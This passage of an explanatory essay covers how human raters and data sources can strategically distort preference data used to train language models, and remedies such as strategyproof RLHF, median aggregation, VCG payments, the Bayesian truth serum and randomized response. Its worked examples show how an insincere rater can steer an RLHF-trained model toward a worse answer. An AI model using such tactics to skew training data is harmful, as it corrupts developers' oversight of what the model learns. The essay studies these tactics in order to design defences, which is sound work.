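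Other people try to influence algorithms for profit. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) mentions website owners who rewrite their pages to rise in search rankings and sellers who pay for fake reviews. A language model trained on the web learns from these pages too. As more people ask AI systems which hotel to book, hotels have more reason to write with those systems in mind.

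### Burying a rival answer

Raters can influence a model more directly, because developers train on their picks. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic once they understand how a developer combines their answers. It cites Siththaranjan and co-authors' finding that standard RLHF implicitly uses the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

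Suppose five raters compare three answers about rent control: one favourable, one balanced and one nonsensical. Three raters rank the favourable answer first and the balanced one second. The other two reverse that order. All five rank the nonsensical answer last. If each rater compares every pair honestly, the favourable answer wins 8 comparisons, the balanced one 7 and the nonsensical one none.

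The two raters who like the balanced answer can change this by picking the nonsense over the favourable answer. The favourable answer then wins only 6 comparisons, the balanced one still wins 7, and the nonsense wins 2. The two raters get the result they wanted, but the data now contains two insincere votes for the nonsense.

### One rater against four

How much damage can one such rater do? Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, considered k raters who each compare pairs of responses and care about how the finished model behaves. Each rater's reward is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of a response's features:

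$$r_i = w_{i1}f_1 + w_{i2}f_2 + \dots + w_{id}f_d$$

Here f₁ is how much of the first feature the response has, w_{i1} is how much rater i values that feature, and so on for all d features. The developer uses the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate each rater's weights from her picks, then adds up the raters' rewards and trains the model to give the response with the highest total.

In a simplified version of their example, five raters judge two answers about housing:

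| | Accuracy | Praise for rent caps | Footnotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer B | 0 | 1 | 10 |

Four raters value only accuracy, at 1. The fifth values only praise for rent caps, also at 1, so nobody values footnotes. If everyone is honest, answer A totals 40 and answer B totals 1, so the model gives answer A.

Now suppose the largest weight the method allows is 5, and the fifth rater pretends to value footnotes that much by picking the response with more footnotes almost every time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this looks like an intense preference. Answer B's apparent total rises to 50, so the model gives answer B. The fifth rater gains 1, and the other four lose 40 between them.

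The trick works because the honest raters give footnotes a weight of zero, which leaves nothing in their data to offset her exaggeration. If she had exaggerated her wish for praise of rent caps instead, answer B would have scored only 5.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that such manipulation can make the result almost arbitrarily bad when a method adds up raters' estimated rewards. They also find a way to manipulate a method that maximises the reward of the worst-off rater. These are worst cases, in which the rater knows what the others want and how the features combine. A rater who supplies one in 10,000 comparisons to a single pooled reward model would usually have far less influence, though a group of raters acting together would have more than one rater alone.

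### The price of a strategyproof method

A procedure is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting a preference. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof form of RLHF with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total welfare. That limit is 20% with five raters and 1% with a hundred.

The proof relies on a theorem about voting that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite published separately in the 1970s. It covers rules that pick a single winner when at least three options could win and voters may rank them in any order. If no voter can ever gain by misreporting their ranking, the rule must always choose the favourite of one fixed voter, called the dictator.

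To apply this to RLHF, Kleine Buening and colleagues give each possible response its own feature, so that the raters' weights can represent any ranking. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, so by the theorem it must have a dictator. Suppose there are five raters, and the dictator's favourite response is worth 1 to her and almost nothing to the other four. Another response is worth nearly 1 to her and 1 to each of the others. The method selects the dictator's favourite, which has a total value of about 1, even though the other response has a total value of nearly 5.

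Choosing at random doesn't avoid the limit. Gibbard later showed that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a mixture of dictatorships and rules that only ever choose between two fixed options. Suppose each of five raters has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to her and almost nothing to anyone else, but all five value the same plain answer at 0.99. Following a randomly chosen rater gives a total value of about 1, while the plain answer would give 4.95. A vote between two fixed options does no better if the plain answer isn't one of them.

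The limit matters much less when raters broadly agree, because any one rater's favourite is then good for most of them. Developers can also do better when the decision has more structure. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) assume that a model faces a series of two-answer questions and that a person's total welfare is the sum of their welfare from each one. A separate vote on each question is then strategyproof, because it counts only which answer a person prefers, so exaggerating the strength of a preference achieves nothing.

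Their work also shows that in every strategyproof method, other people's reports determine a menu of possible outcomes for each person, and the method gives her the one she reports liking best. Her own report can't change her menu, so she gains nothing by misstating her preferences.

A vote that ignores how strong people's preferences are can choose badly. If three raters slightly prefer one answer and two would find it harmful, that answer still wins. Wojtowicz and colleagues start from reported preferences, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues have to estimate them from noisy choices, which gives people more ways to manipulate the result.

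### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose taking the median of the raters' weights on each feature instead of the sum. In the housing example, the five weights on footnotes are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5, so the median is 0 and the fifth rater's pretence has no effect. The median weight on accuracy is 1, so the model gives answer A.

If the model can adjust each feature separately, the method amounts to a vote on whether it should have more or less of each one. A rater who wants more footnotes gets one vote for more, however strongly she claims to want them. Because the developer only has estimates of the weights, the method chooses the model that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the data.

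The guarantee depends on several assumptions beyond linear rewards, including that the model can adjust every feature independently. Many features of real text conflict, however. Suppose the model has to choose between a brief answer and a detailed one. Three raters value brevity at 5, 3 and 1, and detail at 4, 6 and 2. The medians are 3 for brevity and 4 for detail, so the model gives the detailed answer. The first rater prefers the brief one. If she pretends that detail is worth nothing to her, its median falls to 2 and the model gives the brief answer.

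The data must also be sufficient to estimate each rater's weights on every feature the model could vary. If a rater never compares responses with different numbers of footnotes, her weight on footnotes has to be guessed, and errors in such guesses can let raters gain by misreporting. When the comparisons cover these features well, the most that a rater can gain by misreporting roughly halves each time she makes four times as many comparisons. The bound on lost welfare has a part that grows with the number of raters. To keep that part constant, a developer who doubles the number of raters needs about four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total.

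Finally, the median has to be close to the average, which it isn't when a minority cares a great deal. If 40 of 100 raters use screen readers and need plain formatting while the other 60 don't mind, the median weight on plain formatting is zero, so the method that protects the group from one rater's pretence also ignores the real needs of those 40.

### Raters who want to impress someone

All these results concern raters who want to change the model. Strategyproofness does not affect the motive of a performative speaker, who wants to change what an audience thinks of her.

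Suppose a rater privately prefers an answer sceptical of rent caps, but her employer favours them and can see her picks. Under a strategyproof method, picking the favourable answer can't get her a model she likes better, but it can still get her the employer's approval. With thousands of raters, her pick will almost never change the median, so pretending will almost never give her a model she likes less, as in the large groups that Kuran described.

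If most raters are in her position, the method will train the model on what the employer wants to hear. The developer could also wrongly believe the answers are sincere, because "strategyproof" sounds like it means that.

### Relying less on data that people can game

A developer may also be unable to change how people report their preferences, for example because the data comes from public reviews. Subtracting the expected exaggeration fails if speakers know about it and exaggerate more to compensate. Frankel and Kartik suggest giving the data less weight, so that people have less reason to distort it.

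Suppose a booking platform scores hotels by their ratings. Some owners are readier than others to buy fake reviews, and all of them buy more when ratings have more effect on the score. In a simple case of Frankel and Kartik's model,

$$\text{rating} = \text{quality} + \beta \times \text{readiness to cheat}, \qquad \text{score} = \beta \times \text{rating}$$

where β is the weight that the platform gives to ratings. Quality and readiness to cheat are both measured from their averages, vary by the same amount and are unrelated. The platform wants the score to match quality. Its average squared error is

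$$(1-\beta)^2 + \beta^4$$

The first term is the error from giving real quality too little weight. The second is the error from cheating, which is multiplied by β in the rating and by β again in the score.

| What the platform does | Weight on ratings (β) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores ratings | 0 | 1.00 |
| Trusts them as if nobody cheated | 1 | 1.00 |
| Updates the weight until it fits the data that results | 0.68 | 0.32 |
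| Commits in advance to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Trusting the ratings completely is as bad as ignoring them. Repeatedly updating the weight given to the ratings is much better, but committing to a lower weight is better still. When the weight is close to 0.68, slightly underusing the ratings does almost no harm, while the reduction in cheating is a real gain.

Sticking to a weight of 0.59 is difficult. With less cheating, the ratings become more accurate, and an analyst would find that a weight of 0.74 fits them best. If the platform switched to that weight, its error would fall to about 0.26 until owners noticed, then rise to about 0.37 as they bought more reviews. An AI developer who retrains a model on fresh data every few months and always chooses the best-fitting weights repeats this mistake each time.

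Frankel and Kartik's argument requires that people differ in how much they exaggerate, since the platform could simply subtract a uniform exaggeration, and that the designer has enough influence to change people's behaviour. Frankel and Kartik note that a single bank that underused credit scores would just fall behind its competitors. Similarly, if hotels write their web pages for every AI system, a single developer that underuses those pages will hardly change them and will make its own model less accurate.

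The argument also doesn't apply to statements people made before the system existed. Giving a campaign speech from 1990 less weight now won't make the speaker more candid.

### Charging people for their influence

Another way to deter people from misreporting to get their way is to charge them for the harm their reports do to others. Economists call this the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes recent attempts to apply it to fine-tuning.

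Ana could make her and Ben's office-supplies robot switch from staples to paperclips by exaggerating. Under VCG, the robot chooses the option with the highest reported total, and Ana pays whatever Ben loses because of her report. Exaggerating gets her paperclips worth 54 to her, but she pays 54 because Ben's value falls from 72 to 18, so she gains nothing overall. If she is honest, she gets staples worth 36 to her and pays nothing, because Ben already has what he likes best.

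Unlike the median, this method takes account of how strongly people feel. But it means charging raters, who normally expect to be paid, and Kleine Buening and colleagues consider financial incentives impractical in many real applications. According to *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), payment schemes also mostly deal with one-time feedback, while workers who give feedback repeatedly have more opportunity to misreport now to gain influence later.

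### Paying raters to read and answer honestly

Many raters probably don't care about steering a model and just want to finish quickly. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025) model raters who choose how much effort to put in and whether to report truthfully. They propose a payment scheme, Acyclic Peer Agreement, and hope to prove that it meets three conditions for rewarding honest effort.

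*Carrot and Stick* goes further for comparisons like those in RLHF, using a bonus and a penalty. It assumes that preferences are roughly consistent, meaning that if people usually pick A over B and B over C, they will pick A over C at least as reliably. Each rater then does best by telling the truth when the others do. Raters also earn more when they all tell the truth than when they all follow any other strategy, such as always picking the first response.

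Schemes like these don't require known correct answers, which matters because nobody can verify whether a rater really preferred a response. The simplest alternative is to pay raters when they agree with the majority, but that would encourage anyone with an unusual opinion to hide it.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, devised a payment rule that avoids this problem. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how other people will answer it. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

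$$\text{score} = \log\frac{\text{share of people who gave the answer}}{\text{average share that people predicted}}$$

The average is a geometric mean, which multiplies the predictions together instead of adding them.

The rule works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Suppose residents who oppose rent caps think that 50% of the city opposes them, while supporters put the figure at 30%. An opponent knows that supporters will make lower predictions than hers, so she expects opposition to be more common than the average prediction. A supporter expects the same about support. If they think everyone else will be honest, their expected scores (using natural logarithms) are:

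| Resident's private view | Expected score for answering "oppose" | Expected score for answering "support" |
|---|---|---|
| Opposes caps | 0.26 | −0.17 |
| Supports caps | −0.15 | 0.10 |

Each does better by telling the truth, including the supporters of whichever side is in the minority.

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested whether this works on real people, who don't reason like perfect statisticians. They asked 133 participants which of 72 names and terms they recognised. A third of the items didn't exist, so anyone who claimed to recognise them was exaggerating or careless. They told some participants that the top third of scorers under the truth serum would earn $25, while for others the $25 depended on chance.

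People in the truth-serum group claimed to recognise fewer fake items and about as many real ones, even when Weaver and Prelec also offered 10 cents for every item participants said they recognised. The group spent almost a minute longer on the questionnaire, so some of the improvement probably came from care rather than honesty. In another experiment, participants received payments based on the scores but no explanation of the rule, and they claimed fewer fake items as the survey went on.

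The theory assumes that people start from the same beliefs and update them correctly, and that the sample is large. It also allows for other stable outcomes in which people don't tell the truth. Weaver and Prelec's results suggest that the method can work even when these assumptions don't fully hold. But their participants could gain only small sums by exaggerating. A tenant who would lose friends by opposing rent caps is unlikely to admit her opposition for a chance at $25, and paying her doesn't hide her answer from her friends.

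### Anonymity and added noise

The direct remedy for people who fear an audience is to remove it, either by making answers anonymous or by adding noise that hides individual answers. Both methods have to protect people at the moment they answer, and people have to believe that they are protected.

Much technical work on privacy has a different purpose. Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, fine-tuned models on answers to the World Values Survey. They showed that an attacker with access to a model's parameters could often tell which region a set of answers came from. To prevent this, they tried three ways of adding noise, and for most levels of privacy, randomized response gave the most accurate models.

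In their version, a computer changes some answers after the survey has finished and researchers have combined each group's responses. With four possible answers, the chance of keeping the original is

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+3}$$

where a smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 1, the computer keeps only 48% of the answers. At ε = 9, it would be expected to change fewer than one of the 1,500 in the training set, so it is no surprise that the model is then about as accurate as one trained without noise.

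This noise protects respondents from someone who later inspects the model. It can't recover what a respondent held back because an interviewer was present. If she had flipped the coin herself before answering, even the interviewer would not have known her real view.

Anonymity has its own costs, because it makes careless raters and fake accounts harder to detect. The remedies compare as follows:

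| Remedy | Rater who wants to steer the model | Rater who wants to save effort | Rater who wants to please an employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of estimated weights | Removes most of the gain, under strong assumptions | Little effect | No effect |
| Charges for harm to others | Remove the gain | Little effect | No effect |
| Payments for truthful answers | Help if the money outweighs the influence | Help | Help if the money outweighs the approval |
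| Answers that nobody can trace | No effect, and may make fake accounts easier | May encourage carelessness | Remove the motive, if she trusts the promise |

A developer can combine some of these. To use the median method, the developer needs to know which comparisons came from the same rater, but not who she is, so a random ID number for each rater would be enough. A booking platform could likewise check that a reviewer stayed at the hotel without telling the owner which guest she was.

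### Visible conduct and private opinions

Removing the audience also removes its good effects. Ali and Bénabou point out that people give more to charity, vote more and pollute less when others can see what they do. Publicity also costs less than subsidies or fines.

Suppose a city publishes every cement company's emissions, and the average cut rises from 5% to 20%. The air is cleaner, but the city can now learn less from the cuts about how much the companies think clean air is worth, which it would like to know before spending public money on cleaner kilns. Ali and Bénabou give a similar example, in which strong reputational incentives for companies to be socially responsible make it hard to tell valuable practices from greenwashing.

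They find that some privacy is desirable even for a government that cares only about the public good and can publicise behaviour for free. They note that authorities generally don't publish lists of households that overuse water or energy during rationing, although shaming them would probably reduce consumption.

How a developer should strike this balance depends on what it wants from the people it observes. When raters compare two answers about rent control, the developer mainly wants information, and an audience would do little to improve anyone's conduct, so there is a strong reason to keep the comparisons private. A booking platform wants both information and better conduct. Public reviews give an owner a reason to replace bad mattresses, and confidential answers give the recommender data on how well guests slept. The platform can collect both from the same guest, but if it doesn't keep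 the second set confidential, those answers may inflate as the freelance marketplace's did.
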